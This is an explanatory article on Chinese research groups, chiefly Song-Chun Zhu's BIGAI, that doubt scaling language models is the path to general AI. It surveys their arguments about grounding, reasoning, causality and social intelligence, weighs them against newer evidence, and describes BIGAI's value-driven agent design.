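# Chinese research programs that reject scaling large models as the path to general AI

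## Which Chinese programs look for general AI outside larger models, and what do they reject?

Several Chinese research institutes are trying to build general AI (AI able to do most or all of what human minds can do) by means other than enlarging language models. The best known is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), where the computer-vision scientist Song-Chun Zhu and his colleagues design software agents that act on built-in values and learn from few examples. At Tsinghua University, also in Beijing, a group around the computer scientist Zhang Bo wants to combine the statistical learning used in current systems with explicit knowledge. A looser set of laboratories, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and at Tsinghua and Zhejiang universities, takes components and learning rules from neuroscience. All three efforts began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November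 2022.

### Language models and scaling laws

A large language model is a neural network, a web of simple computing units with adjustable connection strengths called parameters. During training, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text from the internet and other sources. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual size at billions to trillions of parameters and the training text at terabytes. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, reason and use tools.

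Scaling means improving such a model by increasing its size, its training data and the computation spent on it. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, for how much improvement to expect. The quantity it predicts is the loss: the average of $-\log p$ over a text, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A common form is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

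where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, and $E$ a floor that remains because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other constants come from the fit. With $\alpha$ near 0.3, a typical value, a model ten times larger cuts the middle term roughly in half, so gains keep coming but each one costs far more than the last.

The scaling-law formula has no term for general intelligence. Lower loss has gone together with better results on many tests, but the formula doesn't show which ability appears at which loss, so people who accept it can still disagree about whether scaling leads to general intelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that predicting the next symbol already involves reasoning. Hannas and colleagues report that Tang Jie and Huang Tiejun, two Chinese scientists who have led large-model projects, expect the scaling laws to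 keep holding but doubt that this will be enough for general intelligence.

### What 通用人工智能 means

The goal itself has a slippery name. 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) puts "general" in front of "artificial intelligence", so it can mean a machine with the range of a human mind or merely AI with many uses. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China’s Advanced AI Research*, went through hundreds of Chinese documents and found the looser sense the safer one: more broadly capable software, which may or may not come to resemble human intelligence. The translator of an interview with Zhu, in CSET's *Song-Chun Zhu*, accordingly chose "general purpose AI". (CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University in Washington, and both studies by Hannas and colleagues come from it.)

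That translation is too weak for what Zhu means. In its 2026 brochure *迈向通用人工智能* ("Toward General AI"), BIGAI gives "Artificial General Intelligence" as the international name for its subject, works the letters A, G and I into its logo, and promises an agent with the core cognitive abilities of a human being. Beijing's city government used the term for much less in its measures of May 2023, which cover "large models and other general artificial intelligence technology systems" (translated by Hannas and colleagues). By that usage, an ordinary language model already counts as general AI.

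Anyone who reads AGI into every official document will therefore count too many AGI programs. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* concluded that the State Council's August 2025 plan for spreading AI through the economy had made "applied AGI" a national benchmark, but the evidence it offers for this concerns intelligent devices, agents and foundation models. Staff at many companies don't share a definition of AGI either, according to Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*.

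### The institutions

BIGAI grew out of Zhu's change of mind about big data. Zhu, born in 1968 in Ezhou, Hubei province, took his doctorate at Harvard in 1996 and spent 18 years at the University of California, Los Angeles. Thao and Ngo (2025), in *‘I have to do it’*, recount that in 2004 he co-founded the Lotus Hill Institute in his home town to assemble large image datasets. By 2010 he had closed it, convinced that data and machine learning alone would not produce intelligence. Two years later a neural network from Hinton's group won ImageNet, a contest in recognizing photographs, and most of the field took up the data-driven approach he had abandoned. "Just as I turned my back to big data, it exploded," Zhu wrote to the mathematician David Mumford, his doctoral supervisor.

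His objection is a decade older than ChatGPT and also predates the American restrictions on selling chips to China, so he did not invent it in response to either. He also formed it before most of the evidence about large models existed.

In August 2020 Zhu moved to Beijing, telling a friend that he would have "resources that I could never get in the United States". By *Newsweek*'s count, American agencies had put at least $30 million into his research, but a past grant from the Chinese company Huawei had drawn suspicion and made new money harder to find. BIGAI opened the same year as a non-profit institute. The Beijing city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology support it, according to Peking University's *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and BIGAI also lists the Ministry of Education as a supporter. According to CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on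 Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, the institute has room for 1,000 staff and has recruited some 30 top scientists educated at leading American and British universities. Thao and Ngo write that people close to Zhu told *The Guardian* he had received several hundred million dollars in research funding in five years.

BIGAI is closely tied to two nearby universities, Peking and Tsinghua. Zhu is also dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and holds a chair at Tsinghua. He set up undergraduate classes in general AI at both universities in 2021. BIGAI has shared a state key laboratory with Peking University since 2023, and it runs a robotics laboratory with Tsinghua's automation department.

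Outsiders have had trouble classifying BIGAI's work. In 2022, Hannas and colleagues listed it among ten examples of compute-intensive "big data" approaches, though they noted that it departed from them. A later CSET summary describes the institute's research as "brain cognition and neuroscience". BIGAI's *About Us* names cognitive science and developmental psychology as its inspirations, which fits better. The institute's slogan, "small data, big task", refers to the way a child learns many open-ended things from a few examples, and its designers start from what a mind does rather than from how neurons connect.

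Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence opened on June 28, 2018, with Zhang Bo as dean. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, headed its academic committee. Zhang was born in 1935 and has taught at Tsinghua since 1958, according to his official biography, Tsinghua University's *张钹院士简介*. The institute planned to work on basic theory and to partner with Google, Tencent and other companies on algorithms and hardware. At the launch, the university's president, Qiu Yong, said that AI could not advance without theoretical innovation, according to Synced's *Tsinghua University Launches Institute For AI; Hires Google’s Jeff Dean As Advisor* (2018). Zhang's group calls its approach third-generation AI. The first generation reasoned with explicit symbols and rules, the second learns from data, and the third is meant to combine knowledge, data, algorithms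 and computing power.

Two other Tsinghua bodies are easily mistaken for this one. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the internet company Baidu, founded the Institute for AI Industry Research in 2020 to bring AI into industry (Tsinghua University AIR, 2022). The Center for Brain-Inspired Computing Research dates from 2014, draws on seven departments and belongs with the neuroscience-oriented groups. A team under its director, Shi Luping, presented a brain-inspired chip, Tianjic, in 2019.

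Those groups have no common leader. The largest is the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Center for Excellence in Brain Science and Intelligence Technology, which the neuroscientist Muming Poo directs. It dates from 2014 and covers 39 research institutions. In 2018 it set up an innovation park under the Shanghai city government with a budget of $1.5 billion for brain-inspired AI, according to the 2022 study by Hannas and colleagues. In Beijing, the academy's Institute of Automation, under Xu Bo, houses Zeng Yi's laboratory. Zeng works with spiking neural networks, whose units communicate by brief pulses, as neurons do. Researchers at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou build the Darwin series of chips for such networks.

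The same institutions also build large models. The Institute of Automation has a 100-billion-parameter model, Zidong Taichu. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which opened in 2018 under Huang Tiejun to unite neuroscience and computing, produced Wudao 2.0, a model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3.

### Three positions on scaling

Chinese skeptics of large models hold at least three different views. Some think scaling is a dead end, some think it lacks a necessary ingredient, and others think it should continue with additions.

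Zhu has said that continuing to enlarge existing large models "cannot achieve general artificial intelligence". He compares what Chinese developers have done with such models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon, meaning that their progress is real but more of it will not get them there. Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive who chairs the academic committee of Zhu's institute at Peking University, has endorsed a similar judgment, which he credits to the American critic Gary Marcus, about ChatGPT's technical approach.

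Zhu rejects the large model as the foundation of a mind, but he does not object to neural networks as parts of one. BIGAI describes its main prototype, a simulated child called Tong Tong, as a combination of neural networks, probabilistic reasoning and symbolic logic. BIGAI's brochure also includes a chip designer that advertises its product as well suited to very large models.

Zhang Bo takes a milder view, treating scaling as insufficient but not misguided. He would keep the data and compute that scaling depends on and add knowledge to them. In January 2026 he gave the closing talk at AGI-Next, a conference at Tsinghua that ChinaTalk translated in *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). He said that machines that act usefully on our behalf already exist, but that machines able to bear responsibility do not, and that building them would be technically very difficult. He also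 said that he used to oppose his students' starting businesses but that, since large language models appeared, he thinks the best of them should. This advice suggests that he doesn't consider the technology a dead end.

Zeng Yi is usually grouped with Zhang as someone who thinks large models lack an ingredient, but his stated position is stricter. His team "firmly believes" that people can achieve AI that is "truly meaningful and beneficial to humans" only by mirroring the brain's structure and mechanisms and the laws of natural evolution. That largely rules out a language model with a few brain-like parts. But the claim is about AI worth having, so someone could accept it and still believe that scaling will produce a worse kind of general AI. Zeng is therefore close to Zhu on what to build, but his team's statement doesn't show what he thinks scaling can achieve.

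Tang Jie is the clearest example of the third position. He is a Tsinghua professor who founded Zhipu, one of China's main large-model companies. He has said that the scaling law "still has a long way to go" but does not guarantee general AI, and that studying the human brain may show what to add. At AGI-Next he said Zhipu would "probably keep scaling" while it looked for new paradigms, and he listed what models still lack compared with people: integrated senses, lasting memory, continual learning and self-awareness. By his account, his laboratory was doing well internationally in 2019 in knowledge graphs, which store facts as a network of linked items. It put that work aside for large models.

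Zhang Yaqin faults language models for wasting computation, for how they cut text into tokens, and for failing to "truly understand the physical world". He proposes bringing back knowledge graphs and combining language models with them and with physical first principles. His proposal is close to Zhang Bo's, and differs mainly in that it starts with the large generative model and adds to it.

Huang Tiejun expects the scaling laws to keep holding, but he describes what language models have as "static emergence based on big data". Hannas and colleagues understand him to think that general AI requires combining such models with brain-inspired AI and with embodiment, meaning a physical or simulated body through which a system senses and acts. If so, his position is closer to Zhang Bo's than to Tang's, though people tend to group him with Tang because BAAI builds large models.

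Xu Bo and Muming Poo run two of the main centers of brain-inspired research, yet both think that embodiment and contact with an environment will help language models grow toward general AI. They would use learning rules from biology to improve or even replace backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a network's parameters. This would deeply change how the models learn, but its aim is to make large networks better. Their approach is more accommodating of large models than that of Zeng, whose laboratory is in Xu's institute.

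### Beside the large-model companies

These programs are the smaller part of Chinese AI. Hannas and colleagues wrote in 2022 that compute-intensive work on big data took most of the resources and attention in China, as it did everywhere else. By the spring of 2024, Beijing's Haidian district alone had about 1,300 AI companies, more than 90 of which were developing large models. Wu Yongming, the chief executive of Alibaba, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Zhu told the Chinese broadcaster CGTN that most people at companies who talk about AGI are entrepreneurs using the term to raise funds and attract attention.

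The companies have lately begun to talk about limits too, though they don't go as far as Zhu. Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) reported that several executives at AGI-Next warned that chat-based products were nearing their limits and called for autonomous agents. In the same week BAAI's present director, Wang Zhongyuan, said that competition was no longer about parameter counts, according to zhangxinyue (2026), writing for the news site TMTPost. But the agents the executives had in mind run on large models. Yang Zhilin, whose company Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, used his talk to explain how his team had trained one with a trillion parameters. Tang said that users who asked Zhipu's GLM 4.5 to program a playable version of the game *Plants vs. Zombies* got code full of bugs. His team responded by collecting a large number of programming environments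 and training the model in them by trial and error, with automatic checks of the results. This training does more than add parameters, but it still builds on a large model.

The evidence for a broad Chinese turn away from language models calls for the same caution. For their 2025 study, Hannas and colleagues, who want the American government to fund alternatives, searched for Chinese papers on general AI and language models, kept 63, and singled out 24 that address the models' shortcomings. Some of these come from BIGAI and Zeng's laboratory. Others are about fine-tuning language models more efficiently, writing better prompts for them or adapting them to special subjects, which is routine work for people who intend to keep using them. Tang Jie and Yang Zhilin co-wrote one of these, on controlling the text that a model generates.

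## Why do these scientists think larger language models will not become general AI?

Zhu's comparison of scaling language models to climbing Everest to reach the moon holds only if there is some ability that they cannot gain from more text, parameters or computation.

In a statement that Hannas and colleagues translated, Zhu says large models are uninterpretable by nature, may leak data, have no cognitive architecture (a fixed arrangement of memory, perception, reasoning and decision parts) and cannot reason about causes or mathematics. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, adds that they need too much data and computing power, lose old knowledge when they learn something new, and cannot detect their errors or identify the causes.

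Most of the experiments behind these claims date from 2023 and early 2024 and tested GPT-4 and its predecessors. Some of the claims hold much better than others for newer models.

### Language without a link to the world

The fullest version of the case is *Brain in a Vat*, a review that BIGAI researchers Ma, Zhang and Zhu published in July 2023, four months after GPT-4 appeared. The title refers to a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who imagined brains that a supercomputer supplies with false sensations. Putnam argued that such a brain could talk fluently about vats, but its word "vat" would not refer to any real vat, because nothing connects the word to real vats.

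Ma and colleagues think a language model is in the same position because it learns only which words tend to follow which. Words get their meaning from a connection with the world, which philosophers call grounding, so any meaning in the model's output comes from its human readers. People have found sense even in "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which Noam Chomsky made up as an example of grammatical nonsense.

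The review contains one small experiment on grounding, in which Ma and colleagues had two GPT-4 sessions talk to each other, starting from the remark "It is hot today." Within a few exchanges, the sessions were thanking each other and wishing each other a nice day, and they kept doing so. Ma and colleagues interpret this as the endless loop that ungrounded language falls into. But they report only one conversation, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be a polite assistant. Two such assistants with no task would probably end up in the same loop whether or not their words referred to anything.

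The larger difficulty is that Putnam's argument is about reference, not performance. His brain in a vat speaks perfectly well, so a lack of grounding doesn't predict failure on any test. To show that models are limited in what they can do, Ma and colleagues need a second, testable premise that an ungrounded system will fail wherever its training text gives it no guidance.

### Exams, symbols and proofs

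Ma and colleagues rely mostly on other groups' tests of GPT-4, and they conclude that its high scores came from memorization. In one collection of exams, GPT-4 scored 89.6% on the math section of the SAT, the American college admission test, where humans averaged 66%. On fill-in-the-blank math questions from the *gaokao*, the Chinese equivalent, it scored 16.1%, while humans averaged 73%. Ma and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the original version of a 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad problem, after other researchers had reported success on a simplified version. GPT-4 found the right function, $f(x) = 1/x$, which is easy to guess, but its proof was wrong.

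Later results have weakened this part of the case the most. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which it made from an existing language model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and a program rewards the correct ones. During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that DeepSeek used no other kind of training after the initial text prediction.

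Scores on general exams also rose. The best model scored 8% on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, when Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

Zhu's statement that large models lack mathematical reasoning is no longer true. Memorization could explain high exam scores, but not a proof that didn't exist before. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. In November, AI helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In December, a team of AI agents at Google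 DeepMind, working with the mathematician Carlo Pagano, proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*.

R1-Zero's results don't fully refute his view, because its gains came without additional parameters and so don't show that size alone is enough. In January 2025, Hannas and colleagues wrote that there was no theoretical reason to expect reasoning to emerge from ever better prediction of the next word, and that models lacked a core "reasoning engine". They had a point about prediction, which alone took DeepSeek's model to only 15.6%. But DeepSeek raised that score by training the same network further, without building a separate engine.

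The claim that models only imitate logic draws on a more careful experiment. Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), including Zhu, tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 in May 2023 for *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners*. They generated ten family trees, each with 26 people and about 35 basic facts about who is whose parent and who is male or female. Rules then yield 28 further relations, from "father" to the daughter of a cousin. One version used the relations' ordinary names, and the other called them "r1", "r2" and so on. The logic was identical, so a system that reasons from the stated rules should do equally well on both.

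The models had to judge whether a statement follows from the facts and rules (deduction), work out a rule from facts (induction), and pick the facts and the rule that explain an observation (abduction). The table compares GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, with a conventional logic program.

| Task | GPT-4, ordinary names | GPT-4, symbols | Random guessing | Logic program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
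| Deduction | 91.1% | 67.6% | 50.1% | 100% |
| Induction | 53.9% | 8.9% | 3.6% | 57.1% |
| Abduction | 69.2% | 44.2% | not given | 100% |

Tang and colleagues also tested GPT-4 without the rules. With ordinary names, it still judged 90.4% of the statements correctly, compared with 90.0% when it was given the rules. It did not need to reason from them because it had already learned what an aunt is from its training text. This is good evidence that in 2023 a model could score well on familiar material even if its reasoning was weak.

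*Brain in a Vat* overstates how badly the models did. Ma and colleagues write that performance fell almost to chance when symbols replaced the words. This was true of ChatGPT on deduction, but GPT-4 stayed well above chance. The sample question they print, about a bear, a cow and a squirrel, also comes from a different dataset, where the change made hardly any difference. Without step-by-step prompting, ChatGPT got 69.0% of the simplest questions in that dataset right with words and 69.1% with symbols. Tang and colleagues explain that common sense doesn't help with sentences such as "The squirrel needs the dog", so replacing the words with symbols doesn't make the questions harder for the model.

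Misleading words can still cause errors in newer models. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) gave four models a dictionary that assigned a word to each digit and operator, then an addition written in those words. In one case, "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" stood for 34825 + 6071. The two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, always treated the problem as a sum. The two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, sometimes answered the question about France or gave confused responses. Such failures were rare unless the words formed a request. All four models date from January 2025 or earlier.

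But "not symbolic reasoners" is wrong as a claim about what models can do. About 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. Every step in such code must follow from formal rules, and one wrong symbol breaks the proof. So these models can produce long chains of exact symbolic reasoning, whatever happens inside them. The argument still applies to their reliability, since irrelevant associations can lead a model to make mistakes on a task it can do.

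### Causes and other people's minds

A correlation doesn't show what causes what. To find out, somebody has to intervene and see what changes. These scientists argue that a language model, which only observes text, can learn that two things go together but not why.

Ma and colleagues support this with Corr2Cause, a test by Jin and colleagues in which a model is told which variables correlate and must judge whether a causal claim follows. GPT-4 scored 29.1 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both rejecting valid claims and accepting invalid ones. Guessing yes or no with equal probability scored 20.4. Models that Jin and colleagues trained on the task improved, but failed again when the variables were renamed.

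They also cite an experiment from developmental psychology in which children try combinations of objects on a machine to find out which ones, called "blickets", make it light up. In a computer version that Zhu helped to develop, language models did no better than random choice. Ma and colleagues conclude that knowledge has to come from acting as well as reading, which they call "the unity of knowing and acting".

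The premise that text contains only correlations is weak, because text also contains countless reports of interventions that other people made, including most of experimental science. Language models can also learn by acting. R1-Zero learned by trying solutions and finding out whether they worked, which is a narrow form of the trial and error that Ma and colleagues call for. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 came close to human performance in a game of discovering new elements by combining old ones. R1 still did worse than o1 and explored less efficiently than people did, and it kept retrying combinations that had already failed. Whether language models need a body to learn about the physical world is a separate dispute.

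Zhu's colleagues have particularly emphasized social understanding. *Evaluating and Modeling Social Intelligence* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 75 people with GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4 on two kinds of puzzle. In one, somebody walks around a small campus looking for a favorite food truck. Only four of the five trucks come on any day, and the walker can see only the neighboring squares. The solver has to infer the walker's preferences from the route. For example, someone who looks at all four trucks and then goes back to an earlier one was presumably hoping for the fifth.

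People who read the puzzles as text got the complete order of preference right 48% of the time, compared with 21% for GPT-4 and 0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. After one worked example, people reached 64% and GPT-4 reached 41%, but GPT-4 improved only on puzzles of the same type as the example.

In the second puzzle, people and GPT-4 models had to choose a route that would show an observer as early as possible which of two restaurants the walker was heading for. People tended to choose a route that began with a step away from the wrong restaurant. The GPT-4 models tended to choose the shortest route, which doesn't take the observer into account. Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models didn't represent other minds at all, while people reason at least as far as "he thinks that I want this".

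That conclusion goes further than the data support. The restaurant puzzle has no single right answer, so the models lost partly because their answers differed from people's taste. The food-truck result is firmer, though people also failed about half of those puzzles, and all three models predate the reasoning models.

Newer evidence supports a weaker version of the claim. In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models, including GPT-5.1, play characters in 5,702 invented social situations. Human judges compared the answers in pairs and explained their choices. They criticized what the characters did more often than how well the models read other characters' feelings. For example, a model might notice the tension between two friends but do nothing useful about it. Some models that performed similarly in science and programming performed very differently in these situations,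 so skill at solving problems doesn't automatically bring social skill. But no people competed against the models, so the rankings don't show how far the models are from human ability or whether they have reached a limit.

### Goals of their own

Zhu's most distinctive argument is that language models have no drive of their own and act only when prompted. Ma and colleagues argue that no list of completed tasks can show general intelligence, because if an agent isn't generally intelligent after $N$ tasks, completing task $N+1$ won't make it so. A general agent must be able to handle an unlimited range of tasks, including ones nobody has defined, so it has to come up with new tasks itself. To do that, it needs a drive, as animals have drives to survive and reproduce, and a model of the world in which to plan. BIGAI's own agent design, with its slogan "small data, big task", starts from these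 requirements.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has published measurements relevant to part of this argument. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Completing a job that takes a person 27 hours requires breaking it into parts and usually changing the plan along the way. Models that finish such jobs are doing what Ma and colleagues list as one of their requirements, generating new tasks within a given context.

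However, language models work on jobs that somebody assigns them rather than choosing their own. This part of the argument holds, but largely as a matter of definition. If general AI must want things of its own accord, then a language model that waits for instructions isn't general AI, however capable it is. If general AI means being able to do most or all of what human minds can do, then a system that did all of it on request would come very close, and many buyers would prefer it to one that acts without being asked.

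No finite test could confirm that a system, including any that BIGAI builds, meets the requirement of unlimited tasks.

### Errors, data and energy

Hannas and colleagues explain the argument about hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) in terms of how neural networks store what they learn. A network fills gaps between the examples it has seen, and unlike the brain, it doesn't keep facts apart from the guesses that fill those gaps. The mechanism that lets it answer new questions therefore also produces falsehoods. Hannas and colleagues cite studies in which wrong answers became more likely as models grew more complex.

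All this may be right without setting a limit. An error rate can be impossible to bring to zero and still keep falling, and an outside check can catch many of the errors that remain. METR's figures suggest that both the progress and the remaining problem are large. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model is equally likely to go wrong in every hour of a task. If $h$ is its time horizon, its chance of finishing a task of length $t$ is then

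$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

With a horizon $h$ of 27 hours, the model would finish half of the 27-hour tasks, but it would reach 90% reliability only on tasks of about four hours and 99% only on tasks of about 23 minutes. On the same assumption, a model with a one-hour horizon would reach 99% only on tasks of less than a minute. The longer horizon is a great improvement, but it isn't enough for work in which one failure in a hundred is too many.

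OpenAI's mathematical results are similarly mixed. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), its model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or advanced roughly one in eleven, and OpenAI withdrew three of the resulting papers the next day because of a sign error. Zheng's complaint that models don't detect their own errors still describes a real problem, particularly where no program can check the answer.

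One argument is based on a comparison with the brain. Developers train language models on trillions of tokens, while a child hears only a tiny fraction of that, and a human brain runs on about 20 watts. Li Wu, who directs a state laboratory for cognitive neuroscience at Beijing Normal University, thinks that networks that work so differently from the brain will not reach true intelligence however many parameters they have. This argument is the easiest to accept but proves the least, because inefficiency only makes a method expensive unless the data or electricity runs out first.

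A better version of the argument concerns learning from a few examples. In tests of abstract reasoning such as ARC, the test-taker sees a handful of colored grids and has to find the rule that transforms one into another. Ma and colleagues reproduce results in which GPT-4 solved 11.9% of a text version in 2023. Models have since caught up, though it took a lot of effort, and people still seem to need far fewer attempts. De Leeuw and colleagues write that OpenAI's o3 did very well on ARC, probably by trying huge numbers of possible solutions. The organizers then released a harder version, on which models did badly until reasoning models and programming agents improved the scores, and have since released a third.

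Continual learning, the ability to keep adding knowledge after training, is also unsolved. Tang and colleagues trained a small model, LLaMA-7B, on 1,258 facts from their family trees and then changed some of them. The model scored 51 on the changed facts with ordinary names and 41 with symbols, where 100 means it always ranks the correct answer first. It also lost some of the facts that should have stayed the same. An ordinary database made every change correctly and took 19 seconds per thousand facts, compared with 41.5 minutes for the model. Results from a 2023 model of that size are weak evidence about the best current models, but Tang Jie still listed continual learning among the missing abilities in January 2026.

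### How many Chinese scientists agree?

Most of what English-speaking readers know about these opinions comes from the January 2025 study by Hannas and colleagues. They collected public statements by senior scientists at leading institutes, then looked for research to match. They searched CSET's own database, using Chinese and English keywords for both general AI and language models, and found 35 papers published since 2021 with mainly Chinese authors. They found 43 more through web searches. The lead analyst rejected 15 of the 78 as off topic, and a subject expert chose the 24 examples from the remaining 63.

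This method can show that people in senior posts express these doubts openly and that their laboratories publish on them, but not how common the doubts are. The expert was looking for papers about shortcomings, so 24 out of 63 is not a rate of skepticism. Researchers who expect scaling to work may never use the search terms. Hannas and colleagues also didn't compare China with another country. They say themselves that the Chinese criticisms resemble those of experts elsewhere, and the same search in American journals might turn up just as many. Several of the scientists they quote lead programs that compete with large models for funding, which gives those scientists a reason to stress the models' faults.

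Other evidence on Chinese opinion is limited. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, calls skepticism about large models the prevailing view and cites a Chinese Academy of Sciences survey in which most experts viewed the models' development negatively. That survey appeared in March 2023, before China had its own chatbot, and Fu notes that some experts may have changed their minds since. Some of the other skeptics he quotes are worried about waste. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, objects to companies repeatedly building the same basic models, but this objection doesn't address whether the models can become general.

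### Zhu's reply in July 2026

Zhu maintained his position in *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏* ("Song-Chun Zhu: Don't let 'Musk faith' lead China's AI industry astray"), an interview by the journalist 晓静 (2026) for Tencent's technology news service during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July. He granted that models had become better at producing text, holding conversations and using tools, and that they were useful for work such as programming. But he said that people were mistaking gains in particular abilities for signs that general AI was near, and he also blames this mistake for an investment bubble.

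His reasons were mostly about architecture and values. He said that different animals have different cognitive architectures, and that training cannot take an animal beyond what its architecture allows. He argued that a language model works with statistical relations within sequences of text, and that without stable causal mechanisms, goals and values, its abilities won't carry over reliably to open situations. At the conference he described social intelligence, including the ability to guess intentions and understand what people leave unsaid, as the last barrier to general AI, and said that all current large models fail at it completely. *Social Arena* found weaknesses in this area, but the models it tested were far from failing completely.

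Zhu also compared scaling to a student getting many exam papers in advance and never learning to think. Three months later, OpenAI published its model's results on problems for which no answer sheet existed. Zhu could fairly reply that enlarging models was only part of what produced those results. But the additions that mattered were reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools, which developers added to language models without the architecture of goals and values that he considers indispensable.

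## How is BIGAI's value-driven agent supposed to work?

Zhu uses a crow as his model for general AI. In *AI: The Era of Big Integration*, an English booklet from his years in Los Angeles, he retells two Japanese researchers' report on wild carrion crows. A crow finds a nut but can't break the shell, even by dropping it from a height. It puts the nut on a road, where a car crushes it, but the kernel is then in traffic. The crow watches an intersection and notices that cars stop at certain lights. It then perches on a wire above a crosswalk elsewhere, drops a nut, waits for a car to crush it and for the pedestrian light to come on, and walks out to eat.

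Zhu concludes from this that the crow acts on its own, doesn't need big data, and is efficient. He contrasts it with the parrot, which repeats words without connecting them to anything around it, as he thinks data-driven chatbots do. He grants that parrot-like AI can be commercially useful and that the analogy doesn't settle every question about intelligence.

The crow example leaves at least two questions open. The first is how much the crow has to learn. Evolution gave it its eyes, its brain and probably much of its skill at judging moving objects, which partly explains why it needs few examples. The second is whether the crow understands what the lights do to the cars, since its behavior would look the same if it had only learned that it is safe to walk when the cars stand still. Zhu assumes that the crow understands, because he criticizes machine learning for being unable to carry causal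 knowledge from one intersection to another.

Song-Chun Zhu's slogan for his alternative is "small data, big task." Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2020) explain it most fully in *Dark, Beyond Deep*. (The first author is Yixin Zhu, then in Song-Chun Zhu's laboratory; Song-Chun Zhu is the last.) They describe the usual practice in computer vision as "big data for small tasks," in which developers use many labeled pictures to train a network for one narrow job, such as naming the objects in a photograph. They want a single system with enough common sense to do many different tasks after little training.

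That contrast fitted the AI of 2020 better than it fits today's. Song-Chun Zhu repeated the slogan in a 2023 lecture, *Small Data for Big Tasks*, but by then the main competing approach was the large language model, which people use for many tasks. Only "small data" still clearly distinguishes his approach, so it matters how much data BIGAI's own design would need.

### Five kinds of hidden knowledge

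Yixin Zhu and colleagues list five things people understand about a scene that aren't visible in its pixels: functionality, physics, intent, causality and utility. They call these the "dark matter" of vision, after the invisible matter that astronomers infer from its effects. The crow seems to use most of them when it cracks nuts with cars, works out what makes the cars stop, and avoids risking its life for a nut.

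Causality is the foundation of the other four. To understand an action such as opening a door, a system has to identify what the action changes (the door was closed and is now open), because people open doors with many different movements. In one experiment, people and reinforcement-learning programs had to escape from virtual rooms by finding every combination of lever movements that unlocked the door. Later rooms looked different but had the same hidden causal structure, and the last one had an additional lever. People came close to the best possible performance, and their earlier practice helped them with the additional lever. Only one of the programs benefited from practice. But the people had used doors and switches all their lives, while the programs had been trained only on the experiment. The result therefore shows how much prior knowledge helps, but not that people starting from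 nothing can learn causes from little data.

People who see a photograph of a dog that appears to float can use their knowledge of physics to infer that it's on a glass table. One model of this ability treats the mind as a rough physics simulator. To judge whether a stack of blocks will fall, the simulator runs many times with slightly different guesses about the blocks, and it estimates stability as the share of runs in which the stack stays up.

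Functionality is what an object is good for. One program was shown a single demonstration in which a person chose a hammer to crack a nut. It then picked a wooden leg as its tool from a table of unfamiliar objects by analyzing how a hand would hold each one, which part would strike the nut, and with what force. The right tool also depends on the user's body, since a robot with a two-finger gripper can copy a person's swing exactly and still lose its grip on the hammer.

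Intent explains why people move as they do. A program may not recognize a vending machine or a food truck in blurry surveillance video, but it can infer from people's paths that something there attracts them. The model gives each such object a field of attraction, much like gravity.

A utility function $U$ represents a person's preferences as numbers, called utilities, so if they prefer $a$ to $b$, then $U(a) > U(b)$. One program learned which pressures people find comfortable from the chairs they chose and simulations of the forces on 14 parts of the body.

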